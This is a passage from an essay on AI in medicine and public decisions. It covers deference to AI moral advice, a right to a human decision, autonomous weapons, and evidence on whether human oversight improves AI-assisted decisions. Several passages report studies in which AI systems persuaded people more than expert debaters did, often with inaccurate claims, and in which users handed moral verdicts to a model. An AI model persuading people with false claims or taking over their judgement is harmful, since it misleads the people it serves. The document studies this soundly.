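*The promise and perils of AI in medicine* (2025) distinguishes doctors who lose a skill through lack of practice from doctors who never learn it because a new technology makes it redundant. The second group may be the greater worry for a hospital, since experienced doctors at least remember making decisions without the technology.

There is very little evidence about moral skill. *A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition* (2026) found mostly conceptual work and narrative reviews. The best-known field evidence comes from a 2025 colonoscopy study by Budzyń and colleagues, described in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026). It examined experienced doctors who had started using AI to help them find adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. In procedures without AI, their detection rate fell from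 28.4% before AI was introduced to 22.4% afterwards.

This result is tentative because the study covered only 19 doctors, and the patients before and after differed in ways that affect detection. The number of adenomas found per colonoscopy did not fall significantly, which is hard to explain if the doctors had lost skill. Finding adenomas also depends mainly on perception, so even a firm result would be weak evidence about moral judgement. A hospital can measure its detection rate but has no such figure for how well its doctors weigh a promise against a need, so it might not notice if they got worse at it.

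### What moves people when a machine gives moral advice

Hills allows that people may take moral advice if they assess it critically. Landes, Francis and Everett (2026), in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, tested whether people do this. Their three studies used everyday dilemmas, such as whether to keep a promise to sell your uncle a laptop for $200 after finding you could get $300 online. GPT-4o wrote each four-sentence piece of advice. Participants marked their answers on a 100-point scale from selfish to altruistic.

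In the first study, 189 people in Britain read either selfish or altruistic advice. Those who read the selfish advice gave answers about 13 points more selfish. Attributing the advice to ChatGPT rather than a human philosopher made no significant difference, although participants rated the human as more reliable.

In the second, 490 people answered a dilemma and then asked a chatbot questions. It gave half of them useful replies and the rest nonsense, such as suggesting daily interpretive dance to someone whose teammates weren't doing their share. The chatbot then gave everyone ordinary advice on the original dilemma, and they answered it again. People who had received nonsense trusted the chatbot much less than the others did, but its advice changed their answers about as much.

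The third study, with 663 people, varied the reasons while always recommending the selfish option:

| What came with the recommendation | Effect on answers |
|---|---|
| Good reasons | More selfish, with no significant difference from giving no reasons |
| No reasons, only a restatement of the dilemma | About 7 points more selfish |
| Absurd reasons, such as that laptops may become sentient | About 7 points more altruistic |

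Landes and colleagues conclude that people check whether advice seems good enough and, if nothing looks wrong, defer to it. Absurd reasons put people off the advice, but good reasons didn't make it more persuasive. *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025) reports a similar result.

Another possible explanation is that the "good reasons" told participants nothing new, since most people can see why someone would want an extra $100. Reasons might have more effect in a case like the hospital's, where a doctor could easily overlook one. The shifts were also modest, and the researchers had not predicted that absurd reasons would backfire. *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults* (2026) reported larger changes, with more than 30% of participants completely reversing a moral judgement after reading a model's counterarguments, but it did not compare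 these with arguments from a person.

People's suspicion of machines may protect them less than we would expect. Myers and Everett state two of their findings in the title of their 2025 paper, *People expect artificial moral advisors to be more utilitarian and distrust utilitarian moral advisors*. According to Landes and colleagues, Myers and Everett also found that people trust a human moral adviser more than an AI one that gives identical advice. A doctor might therefore be wary of a system that recommends moving A because B would gain more, and relax when it talks about promises. But in Landes and colleagues' own studies, people who trusted an adviser less still followed its advice about as much, so wariness may not keep the doctor's judgement independent.

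The advice in those studies was short, and participants couldn't argue with it. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) covers 18,978 full conversations with 6,923 people. In most of the experiments, an AI system or a human tried to persuade someone of a position on British policy. Elite debaters, four of them world champions, moved opinion by 8.3 percentage points more than a chat about a neutral topic did, and the AI systems moved it 4.6 points more than the debaters. In a test where people could donate any part of a £1 bonus to charity, AI raised the average donation by about 21p compared with a neutral chat, while professional fundraisers raised it by about 7p.

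The AI systems' persuasive advantage seems to come from how much they can write quickly. They wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had trained against it. The number of factual claims in a conversation predicted how much people changed their views, and inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones. People could barely tell when their partner was making things up.

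These were policy questions, and the researchers had told the AI systems to persuade, which a hospital presumably wouldn't do. The AI systems' effect also fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 among the people resurveyed five to ten months later. But that decline helps little in intensive care, where the doctor acts on the advice within minutes.

Some people ask AI for moral verdicts outside experiments. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's model Claude from one week of December 2025. Another Claude model rated each conversation for signs that the user was handing over value judgements. The severe form, in which the user systematically leaves moral judgement to the model, appeared in between one in 10,000 and one in 1,000 conversations. These users typically asked whether they were in the wrong or whether a partner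 was manipulating them, and they usually accepted the verdict and rarely pushed back.

The researchers looked for signs of three problems: false beliefs, borrowed value judgements and actions that the model had scripted. They found moderate or severe signs of at least one in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, and about 5% of those about health. The model's ratings were within one step of a human's over 95% of the time, but that is a generous standard on a four-step scale. The study found no clear case of users adopting values that weren't their own, but it would have detected one only if the user had said so in the same conversation.

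In a separate set of conversations, users rated those with moderate or severe signs of these problems more favourably than average. A hospital that chose the adviser its doctors liked best might end up with the one that did most of their judging for them.

### A final say after hearing the advice

A doctor who reads the system's case for A and then agrees will probably feel that they weighed the reasons, but that feeling is poor evidence that they did. In the third laptop study, participants mostly said the advice hadn't affected their answer. Those who saw good reasons reported more rethinking than those who saw none, though their answers had shifted no further.

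The hospital could ask doctors to record their own view before they see the recommendation. The recommendation could still influence them, since people in two of the laptop studies shifted towards the advice even after giving their own answer. But a colleague could see from the record that a doctor had changed from B to A, and ask why. The nurse's news about ventilation would be a good reason. If the doctor answered that the system recommended it, they would be admitting that they had deferred, which may be reasonable if the hospital has grounds to trust the system on that kind of question.

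Shorter advice would give the doctor time to check each claim, but it would still influence them, since AI at human length and speed was as persuasive as the trained debaters. The system could also list considerations without recommending anyone. The laptop studies make this look promising, because the recommendation seemed to account for most of the advice's influence, but they never tested reasons on their own.

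A doctor who reads the advice, finds it convincing and repeats its reasons to B's family may still not have judged the case, and this is much harder to spot than when a doctor clicks "accept" without reading. If the supplier gave promises too much weight, that choice could affect every patient through doctors who sincerely agree with it.

People can come to understand things by listening to good arguments, so being persuaded isn't a failure in itself. We can test for the abilities Hills describes by changing the case and asking again, for example whether A would still keep the bed if the hospital had made its promise after B fell ill. A doctor who can answer and say why has understood something, even if the reasons first came from a machine.

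## Whether people are owed a decision made by a person

A doctor who understands the reasons may choose better between A and B. The patients might also claim that the hospital owes them a decision by a person, even if a machine would choose just as well. If they are right, a more accurate system wouldn't remove that claim, just as overwhelming evidence doesn't remove a defendant's right to a trial.

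The legal scholar Aziz Huq (2020) points out in *A Right to a Human Decision* that automated decisions already involve people, who design each system, choose its training data and keep it running. Someone who demands a human decision must therefore want a person to consider their case after the machine has classified them.

### Being considered as an individual

One argument that people are owed a decision made by a person rests on respect. Susienka, in *Bearing the Moral Weight* (2026), argues that when someone faces life in prison or the refusal of a life-saving treatment, the person who decides should appreciate what is at stake for that particular life. They must endorse the judgement as their own and face what it will do. A doctor who passes on a system's conclusion does neither, even if the conclusion is correct. Susienka bases this on "recognition respect", the philosopher Stephen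 Darwall's term for the respect people are entitled to simply because they are moral agents. Doctors and judges also have special duties to their patients and defendants.

Susienka is wrong to add that probability gives us no information about an individual case. If B has an 80% chance of surviving with the bed, that is a reason to think the bed would help B, and a doctor's own estimate would also rest on earlier patients. She is more convincing when she asks for a judgement about her own case instead of a report on people like her. B's family could reasonably object if nobody had checked whether B differed from the patients on whom the forecast was based.

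*The Right to be an Exception to a Data-Driven Rule* (2022) proposes a similar right. Whether a rule respects this right depends on how fully it considers the individual, how uncertain its result is and how much harm it could do. A well-designed system could meet much of this demand by flagging B as an unusual patient and passing the case to a doctor.

The demand for individual evidence is strongest when a decision assigns blame. Huq adapts an example from the philosopher Martin Smith, in which a laptop shows a blue screen 90% of the time. Its owner, who is out, can be 90% confident that the screen is blue now. A friend who walks past and sees blue has a different kind of evidence, because she would have noticed if it were another colour. A court that convicted someone purely on statistics about similar people would have only the owner's kind of evidence, and it would reach the same verdict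 whatever the defendant had done.

A defendant in Wisconsin made a related complaint, that his sentencing judge had used a score based on other people's records. The score came from COMPAS, a program that scores the risk of reoffending. In 2016 the state's supreme court allowed judges to use such scores as extra information, but held that a score may not be the deciding factor in whether an offender can be supervised safely in the community. That keeps the decision with a judge, though it may be hard to tell which factor determined it.

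Human decision-makers also treat people as case numbers. In 2023 ProPublica reported that doctors at the American health insurer Cigna had used a system to reject claims in bulk, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. An official who takes longer may still dislike the applicant, and Huq thinks people sometimes keep more of their dignity in front of a machine that doesn't judge them.

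Solove and Matsumi, in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans* (2024), warn that human failings don't show that machines decide better. They argue that machines push decisions towards what is easy to quantify and lose details that matter in a person's life. The warning is fair, but an inattentive official doesn't show respect either. If people are owed a human decision out of respect, they are owed someone's attention to their case, which is much harder to guarantee than a signature on the decision. Susienka herself doubts that letting people override the system would be enough, because they are under pressure to go along with its output.

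Some people would also prefer the machine. A might fear the doctor's prejudices and want the system to decide, while B's family want the doctor. Since there is only one bed, the hospital can't satisfy both preferences.

### A hearing and the chance of mercy

Huq retells a story from the data scientist Cathy O'Neil about Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman who was refused federal housing assistance after an automated background check wrongly flagged her. The error emerged only when one conscientious person looked into it. People want a hearing partly because they may have information that the system lacks. They may also want to argue that a rule shouldn't apply to them, or to ask for mercy.

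A well-designed system could handle some of these objections. A language model, for example, could compare Taylor's letter with the public records and withdraw the flag within minutes. For a factual mistake like the one in her case, being able to object matters more than whether a person reviews the objection.

Objecting to the rule itself is harder. Computer scientists have worked on "recourse", which means telling people what they could change to get a different result. Ji (2026), in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, notes that recourse usually begins after somebody has set the target. An applicant might learn that a longer job history would get her a flat, but have no way to argue that job history shouldn't count. Ji wants the person affected to be able to understand, question and reshape the decision.

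B's family might similarly argue that the drug error should count, although the hospital's formula has no term for it. A language model could take that argument into account. But a model that could be persuaded of anything would be little use to either family, so the hospital would need to check that its model responded more to good arguments than to the kind of pressure that swayed some of Kim and Flanigan's models.

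Huq doubts that the hope of mercy can support a right to a human decision, because nobody is entitled to mercy. But a prisoner with no right to a pardon may still have a right to have the petition read by someone who could grant one. Designers could give a system the power to make exceptions too. However, a list of exceptions written in advance is only a longer rule, and the next unforeseen case will fall outside it. Leaving exceptions to the model's discretion means relying on the kind of moral judgement that nobody has yet validated for choices between patients.

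The hearing also has to come soon enough to help. Taylor could still use her housing assistance after someone found the mistake, but an appeal the next morning would do little for B.

### Power that people can take away

Another argument for having a person decide is based on legitimate authority. Voters can remove a mayor, and a medical board can take away a doctor's licence. A system that refuses someone benefits exercises public power, but voters cannot remove it.

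However, officials may lawfully adopt rules that leave nothing to decide in the individual case. A numerical speed limit applies to every driver, whatever their reasons for hurrying. Huq notes that American legislatures can change people's rights without giving each person a hearing. If a council may adopt a table of charges, it should arguably be allowed to adopt a program that applies the table. Replacing a program is also easier than removing an American federal judge, who normally serves for life.

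This reply works if officials chose the rule. Huq says they did, since the reasons for a machine's decisions are already in its design. He is right about a threshold that a council debated and set, but less so about the juvenile-probation records in the Allegheny tool, which nobody had to choose deliberately. Voters can't hold officials accountable for a choice that the officials don't know their system contains.

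Susienka also wants people involved in individual cases because someone who has to apply a law must consider whether to obey it. Her examples include people who refused to comply with the Fugitive Slave Act, which required Americans to return people who had escaped from slavery, and juries that refuse to convict. A program would have applied the Act every time. But the same freedom allowed all-white juries to acquit white men who had killed Black people, so whether discretion protects people depends on who has it.

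Officials also limit public power by being slow and expensive. Huq observes that automation lowers the cost of each use of a power. An agency that needs an employee to open every investigation can't investigate everybody, which protects innocent families but endangers children whose cases nobody reaches.

### A right to a better machine

Huq concludes that none of these considerations supports a general right to a human decision. (Susienka wrongly lists him among its advocates.) He suggests a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision" instead. The system would have to avoid flawed training data, meet common performance standards, and comply with due process, privacy and equality requirements.

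His main worry is that human review could cause more mistakes than it corrects. Suppose an automated check rejects 1,000 applicants for housing, 100 of them wrongly. Of those 100, 60 appeal, and so do 300 of the 900 it rightly rejected. If reviewers decide 80% of each group's appeals correctly, they reverse 48 wrongful rejections but accept 60 people who don't qualify, so the number of mistakes rises from 100 to 112. Psyche's *What should you do when a machine's decision does you wrong* makes the same argument about school grades, in a hypothetical case where wealthy parents of students who deserved low marks are the most likely to object.

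The result depends on how accurate the reviewers are. If they were right 90% of the time, mistakes would fall to 76. It also depends on which mistakes are worse. If wrongly refusing someone a home is twice as bad as wrongly giving one, the original 100 wrongful refusals count as 200. The 52 wrongful refusals and 60 mistaken awards that remain after the weaker review count as 164, so even that review is worth having. Huq would answer that giving a home to the wrong person may leave a needier person without one, which is a reason to set the ratio carefully.

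Huq's best historical example is federal sentencing in the United States, where the Supreme Court ruled in 2005 that sentencing guidelines no longer bound judges. Huq treats those guidelines as a very simple algorithm. After the ruling, differences between judges grew sharply, almost doubling in some jurisdictions, and some studies found that racial disparities grew too. Wider differences don't prove that sentences got worse on average, since some judges may have corrected harsh ones. Still, a defendant has good reason to complain if the length of a sentence depends on which judge hears the case.

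Huq would rather repair the system than review its decisions one by one. Repairing a fault helps everyone it would have harmed, including people who would never have appealed. But the repair may come too late for someone already refused a home, and the agency may discover the fault only because that person complained. People can reasonably want someone to complain to as well as a working system.

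Huq also limits his argument to decisions that agencies make in large numbers and can base on good historical data. He thinks machines shouldn't make decisions that require ethical judgement. He would presumably let a system forecast A's and B's chances of survival but not choose between them. This boundary is harder to draw than he suggests, because even a "high risk" label contains a value judgement.

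### Decisions to kill

Lethal force is the hardest case. An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without a further human decision. Sparrow objects that nobody may be responsible for the deaths, and critics also argue that a machine can't hold the authority to kill. Christof Heyns, then the United Nations expert on unlawful killings, wrote in 2013 that machines lack morality and mortality and so should not have the power of life and death over people.

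On this view, nobody should die in an attack unless a person who understands what killing means decided to carry it out and could have decided otherwise. A soldier may see that an enemy is trying to surrender, or may refuse to shoot. A weapon that matches sensor readings to a target profile treats a human being as an object that fits a description.

But soldiers often kill people they never see. An artillery crew firing at map coordinates doesn't consider the individuals there, so if every person targeted were owed individual consideration, much of ordinary warfare would be wrong. A human decision doesn't guarantee respect either. In 2006 Germany's Constitutional Court struck down a law that allowed a minister to order the armed forces to shoot down a hijacked plane, because the law treated the people on board as objects.

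Defenders of autonomous weapons reply that these weapons may spare more civilians. The roboticist Ronald Arkin has argued that machines could follow the laws of war better than soldiers do, because machines don't panic or seek revenge and don't need to shoot first to protect themselves. If he is right, insisting on a human decision would lead to more deaths, and that would be very hard to justify to the victims' families.

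The number of attacks matters as well as the accuracy of each one. Suppose soldiers kill five civilians in every 100 strikes and machines kill two. If machines make strikes so easy that a commander orders 300 instead of 100, they kill six in total, one more than the soldiers would have. For this reason, even Huq thinks there might be an obligation to keep a person involved in lethal drone strikes, if doing so limited their use without seriously harming the war effort.

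The dignity argument is most persuasive against weapons that search for people who match a profile, especially where civilians live. It is weak against a system that shoots down incoming missiles, since no person is the target. The civilian-protection argument needs evidence from real fighting, where enemies try to fool the sensors and civilians behave unpredictably.

Governments remain divided over an international agreement on autonomous weapons. In late 2025 more than 150 states backed a UN General Assembly resolution calling for further work towards one, while the United States and Russia voted against it. The International Committee of the Red Cross wants a ban on autonomous weapons that target people. The main talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose members decide by consensus, so a single state can block an agreement. As of December 2026, no treaty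 specifically on autonomous weapons is in force. A 2023 Pentagon directive called for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which needn't mean that a person approves each target.

### What the law requires

Outside war, some laws already give people part of what they might claim. These three offer quite different things:

| Law | What it guarantees | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
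| Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) | Protection from some fully automated decisions, and usually a human review where the law permits them | Since May 2018 |
| California's Senate Bill 1120 | A human decision when a health insurer refuses, delays or changes care on grounds of medical necessity | Since January 2025 |
| Article 14 of the EU AI Act | Only human oversight of high-risk systems | From December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the system |

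Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's explicit consent. Where the exception is a contract or consent, the person can still ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. The rules are stricter for decisions based on health data. Tech Policy Press' *Human in the loop systems are no panacea for AI accountability* points out the lack of guidance on how to judge the quality of the human review.

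The word "solely" seems to let a company avoid the rule easily by having an employee approve every output. The EU's Court of Justice made this harder in December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. The agency had calculated a woman's credit score, and a lender had then refused her a loan. SCHUFA argued that it had only supplied a number. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender drew strongly on it. By the same reasoning, a supplier's ranking of A and B might count as the decision if doctors nearly always followed it.

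In February 2025 the court ruled on the case of an Austrian woman who had been refused a €10-a-month mobile-phone contract because of an automated credit check. It held that she was entitled to a clear explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to reach the result, and that a mathematical formula alone was not enough. Such an explanation helps people contest a decision, but it doesn't give them one made by a person.

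Article 22 may change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amendments that, according to the digital-rights group EDRi (2026), would turn it from a prohibition with limited exceptions into something weaker. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) found that an early compromise text among the member states appeared to drop this change. The member states agreed on their negotiating position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). White reported the next day, in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, that the European Parliament still had to settle its own position before negotiations could begin. The existing article applies until the negotiations finish.

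California's law goes further, but in the narrow field of health insurance. An insurer may use AI to help review claims, but only a licensed physician or another qualified health professional may refuse, delay or change care as medically unnecessary. That person must be competent in the clinical issues involved, and the tool may not rely solely on data about groups of patients. The law doesn't stop an insurer from approving care automatically, which makes sense if the aim is to protect patients from wrongful refusals. But it sets no minimum time for the decision, so a reviewer could still refuse care after giving the case little attention.

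Article 14 of the AI Act mainly requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. They must also be aware of automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output even when other available evidence contradicts it. For certain uses of remote biometric identification, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Otherwise the article doesn't require a person to make or review each decision.

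The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed these duties. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include emergency patient triage, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices. Systems already in use before those dates are generally exempt unless their design changes significantly, but providers and users of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

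A hospital could therefore comply with Article 14 by having a trained staff member monitor the ranking system, even if that person never considered A or B individually. Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, questions whether such oversight works.

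## Whether a human's final say makes decisions better

The hospital could satisfy the law by training someone to watch the ranking system and giving them the power to stop it. Patients gain from this only if that person tends to step in when the system is wrong and leave it alone when it is right.

Some people think that whether a human should have the final say depends only on whether it makes decisions better. They argue that we should use whichever procedure best serves our values. In some fields, a system makes better decisions than people do, and people who override it mostly make things worse. On this view, people shouldn't have the final say in those fields.

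### Moor's maxims and Conitzer's reasons

In 1979, Moor rejected three "dubious maxims" about decisions that computers should never make. He answered the first, which rules out decisions that people want to make, with the example of a computer that diagnoses illness better than doctors. He answered the second, which rules out decisions that people can make more competently, with the example of work too dull or dangerous for people. He answered the third, which rules out decisions that people cannot override, with the example of cars that crash more often when people take over.

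Moor thought each rule was partly right. A computer could competently decide which shoe you should put on first, but your life would be worse if it did. He objected only to treating the rules as absolute, because each can conflict with something people care about more.

Moor's car example, the one about the final say, is a thought experiment in which he asked readers to suppose that overrides cause accidents. He also chose a field where everybody agrees that fewer crashes are better. To use the argument, a hospital would first have to agree on what counts as harm, and then find out whether its doctors' overrides cause it.

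Moor's examples mostly concern skill. Conitzer's *Why should we ever automate moral decision making?* gives seven reasons to consider automating decisions with a moral side. He doesn't claim that these reasons outweigh the risks in any particular case, and he asks how far people could still check the results.

| Reason to automate | Example | What people can still check |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | A self-driving car has to brake hard or swerve around a crash | Nothing until afterwards |
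| Scale | Deciding which of millions of users should see a sensitive advert | A sample of decisions |
| Complex optimisation | Matching donors with patients in a kidney exchange | Whether the result beats one that people worked out |
| Better knowledge of effects | Proposing a new drug | Little, if people can't follow the reasons |
| A settled, auditable process | Allocating organs without bias or bribery | The system's answers to test cases |
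| People in no state to decide | Holding back an email that someone wrote after a night of drinking | The email, if another person is free to look |
| Cost | Deciding which callers to a health hotline reach a human being | A sample of decisions |

If the kidney exchange system proposed several sets of matches and a committee picked one, much of the moral choice would already have been made in drawing up the shortlist. The number of possible sets grows exponentially, so the system has to leave out nearly all of them, and it can't choose a good shortlist without some way of comparing a younger patient's claim with a sicker one's.

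Choosing between two patients for one bed is much simpler, and a doctor can consider both options. Speed, scale and optimisation are therefore weak reasons to automate that choice. Two of Conitzer's other reasons apply better: the doctor may be exhausted, and a settled process would stop anyone from favouring a friend.

### Do people improve on the machine?

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people performed alone, an AI system performed alone, and the two performed together. In more than 95% of the combinations, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, so the results are direct evidence about whether a human's final say helps.

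The researchers expressed each difference as Hedges' *g*, which is measured in standard deviations. A *g* of 0.5 means that one group's average is half a standard deviation above the other's.

| Comparison | Average difference (*g*) |
|---|---|
| People with AI, against people alone | +0.64 |
| People with AI, against the better of the two alone | −0.23 |
| The same, in tasks where people alone beat the AI | +0.46 |
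| The same, in tasks where the AI alone beat people | −0.54 |

AI usually helped people make better decisions, but when the AI alone was more accurate than the person, involving the person made the decisions worse. A hospital that must keep a doctor in charge therefore has good reason to give the doctor an AI system. But if the hospital could let the system decide, and the system is more accurate than the doctor, giving the doctor a veto would on average reduce accuracy.

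One group of experiments shows the pattern well because it used the same design and an equally accurate AI for different tasks. When people tried to spot fake hotel reviews, they were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, which scored 73% by itself. When they classified pictures of birds, they were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI, which again scored 73% by itself. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at telling when to trust the AI.

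A little algebra shows how good they have to be. Suppose there are two options and the system is right in a share *a* of cases. The person rejects a share *c* of its wrong recommendations and a share *f* of its right ones. Each rejection of a wrong recommendation adds a correct decision, and each rejection of a right one removes a correct decision. The final accuracy is therefore

a × (1 − f) + (1 − a) × c,

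which is higher than *a* only if

c/f > a/(1 − a).

The more accurate a system is, the harder it is for a person's veto to improve on its decisions. If the system is right 73% of the time, people have to reject wrong recommendations more than 2.7 times as readily as right ones for the veto to help. That ratio rises to 9 at 90% accuracy and to 99 at 99% accuracy.

Suppose a system makes 100 recommendations, of which 90 are right, and a doctor rejects four of the ten wrong ones and nine of the 90 right ones. The doctor clearly has some ability to spot errors, since the wrong recommendations are four times as likely to be rejected. But the number of right decisions still falls from 90 to 85. The veto would be worth keeping only if the four errors it caught were much worse than the nine it introduced. If each error caught was three times as bad as each one introduced, for instance, the doctor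 would prevent 12 units of harm and cause nine. People who defend a human veto often care more about stopping a rare disaster than about average accuracy.

Results varied a great deal between the experiments in the meta-analysis, which the averages don't show. The comparison with "the better of the two" is slightly unfair to the combination, because a hospital may not know in advance which is better. The experiments also predate most of today's AI.

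Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, have since repeated the analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find, read and code the studies. By 26 October 2026 the agents had collected 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53). In the 171 comparisons that also tested the AI alone, people with AI again did worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (*g* = −0.35).

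That is a larger loss than in 2024, but the margins of error overlap, so we can't say that combinations are getting worse. The researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage of the agents' work, and the agents may have misread others. Still, two almost entirely separate sets of studies both show a loss.

Combinations did better when people and AI handled different parts of a task. This is a correlation across studies and may reflect other features of the experiments, but it fits the hotel reviews, where both parties made the whole decision and the less accurate one had the final say. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) describes another way to divide the work. The system gives a set of answers that has, say, a 95% probability of containing the right one. If the set contains only one answer, the system acts on it. Otherwise a person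 chooses from the set. On some tasks this has made the joint decisions more accurate.

### The mammography trial

A Swedish breast-screening trial tested AI support in ordinary clinical work. Gommers and colleagues published the full results in January 2026 in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. The trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to have their scans read either by two radiologists in the usual way or by radiologists with help from AI. The AI also sorted the scans by risk, so that most needed only one reader.

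Radiologists with AI found 80.5% of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% for two radiologists without it, and they raised no more false alarms. In interim results, the AI group needed 44% fewer readings. Some cancers found at screening would never have caused harm, so finding more isn't always a benefit. The cancers that women develop between screenings are therefore an important check. These were 12% less common in the AI group, though the difference may be due to chance.

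This is very good evidence for giving radiologists AI. It is weaker evidence for giving them the final say, because no group of women had their scans read by AI alone. The radiologists may have corrected many of the system's mistakes or overruled it when it was right. The trial also had the advantage that a biopsy can settle whether a patient has cancer.

### Following bad advice and rejecting good advice

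People with a veto can accept a recommendation they should have rejected, or reject one they should have accepted.

Automation bias leads to the first mistake. It can make people do the wrong thing because a machine recommends it, or do nothing because the machine raised no alarm. It is partly reasonable, because a busy doctor has more useful things to do than recheck a system that has been right for months. But people can then check less and less because nothing has gone wrong so far, and Sterz and colleagues mention the term "learned carelessness" for this.

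Green describes London police who used live facial recognition and judged its matches correct three times as often as they actually were. The officers did not have to follow the system. Green also reports that training and explicit instructions to check a machine's output reduce automation bias but don't eliminate it.

Checking an AI system's answers can even make things worse. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) told participants that an AI system was right most of the time but not always. In one study, people who could research its answers online became more confident in them, including the wrong ones, probably because people tend to notice evidence for what they already believe. In another study, 192 people discussed hard questions with a 2023 version of GPT-4 that got 75% of them right. Some first read arguments for both possible answers, which helped when the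 model was wrong but didn't improve accuracy overall.

Judges more often make the opposite mistake. Many American courts give judges a score for the risk that a defendant will reoffend or miss a hearing. Green cites evidence from several places that judges often reject recommendations to release people and detain them instead. They were also often harsher on Black defendants than on White defendants with the same score. Walter (2023), in *Human Oversight Done Right*, cites a study by Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac which found that if judges had followed the recommendations, far fewer people would have gone to prison, without making the public less safe.

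Risk isn't the only thing that matters in sentencing. Someone who is unlikely to reoffend may still deserve prison for a serious crime, and a judge who sends them there hasn't misread the score. But that doesn't explain why Black defendants should fare worse than others with the same score.

Officials sometimes do catch a machine's mistakes. Staff in Allegheny County overruled many wrong scores from the child-protection tool, as both Green and Walter acknowledge. The staff had heard the calls and may have learned things from them that weren't in the tool's records. A doctor who has just spoken to A's nurse is in a similar position. The participants who read hotel reviews had only the text that the AI had also processed, and they lowered the AI's accuracy.

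### Unfair recommendations

Lawmakers want overseers to catch discrimination as well as plain errors. Several recent experiments have tested whether they do.

In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) had 528 people screen résumés with simulated AI systems, some of which favoured candidates of a particular race. Without AI, or with a system with no racial preference, people chose candidates of each race at about the same rate. With a biased system, they favoured the same group as the system, in some cases up to 90% of the time. According to HR Dive, people who worked with the most biased systems made decisions only slightly less biased than the recommendations. Wilson said people accepted the bias unless it was obvious.

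In a larger experiment by the European Commission's research centre, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues asked 1,411 human-resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany to make hiring or lending decisions with advice from an AI system. Some had a system designed to be fair, and others had a generic one that discriminated. The professionals were equally likely to follow the advice of either system.

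In an early account, the EU Policy Lab (2024) said that the professionals largely ignored the advice, so this may not be automation bias. The two reports are compatible, since people can follow good and bad advice equally often without following either much. The EU Policy Lab (2025) later reported that the fair system reduced gender bias but did not eliminate it, because the professionals had biases of their own. On this evidence, an employer who wants fairer hiring should improve the system before relying on the recruiter to correct it.

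*Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) reached a more hopeful result, with human review improving on the AI's recommendations. It measured how fairly recruiters treated men and women, on a scale where higher is fairer. The AI's recommendations alone scored at most 0.699. After recruiters reviewed them, the score rose to 0.791, still below the 0.813 for recruiters who searched by themselves. The score was highest when recruiters looked through the recommendations and then did their own search.

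### Green's survey

Governments mostly require human oversight without asking for evidence of this kind. Green collected 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents from around the world and sorted them by what they ask of people:

- Twenty restrict decisions that a machine makes "solely" by itself, as the GDPR does, and most leave the same loophole for token human approval.
- Fourteen stress that officials must keep their discretion, meaning that they can depart from the machine's advice. Green's evidence suggests that they often do this badly.
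- Seven ask for "meaningful" human involvement. None of them says precisely what this means, but they tend to want people who can override the system, understand how it works and consider everything relevant. Green points out that explanations can make people trust a recommendation more even when it is wrong.

His first conclusion is that people can't reliably do what these policies require. His second is that the policies make matters worse, because they reassure the public about flawed systems and shift blame from the people who chose the system to the people who operate it. When Detroit police arrested an innocent Black man after a false facial-recognition match, the police chief, who had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time, blamed sloppy detective work.

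Green's first conclusion is well supported for predictions, though he wrote before most of the experiments on generative AI. He illustrates the second with examples but doesn't measure how often oversight rules lead governments to adopt systems they would otherwise have rejected. Still, his reasoning is convincing in cases like Detroit's, because an agency should improve or stop using a system so unreliable that it needs constant correction.

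Moor's thought experiment about cars led him to conclude that the human override should sometimes be removed. Green would often remove the algorithm instead. He thinks a machine may make most of a decision if it is trustworthy and the decision needs little discretion. If the decision needs a lot of discretion, he thinks people should make it, and should use an algorithm only if it is trustworthy and tests show that it helps them. Before using a system, the agency would have to publish its evidence, including evidence that people can oversee the system, and win democratic approval.

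The choice between A and B needs a lot of discretion, so Green's scheme would leave it with the doctor. The hospital could still provide survival forecasts if it had shown that doctors choose better with them.

Walter is less sceptical of oversight. He agrees that regulators shouldn't assume it works, but wants them to test it for each high-risk use and drop it where it does harm. The simplest test compares what happened under human oversight with what would have happened if nobody had intervened. A hospital could begin by logging every recommendation and what the doctor did. It would still have to estimate how a patient who didn't get the bed would have fared if they had.

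### What an overseer needs

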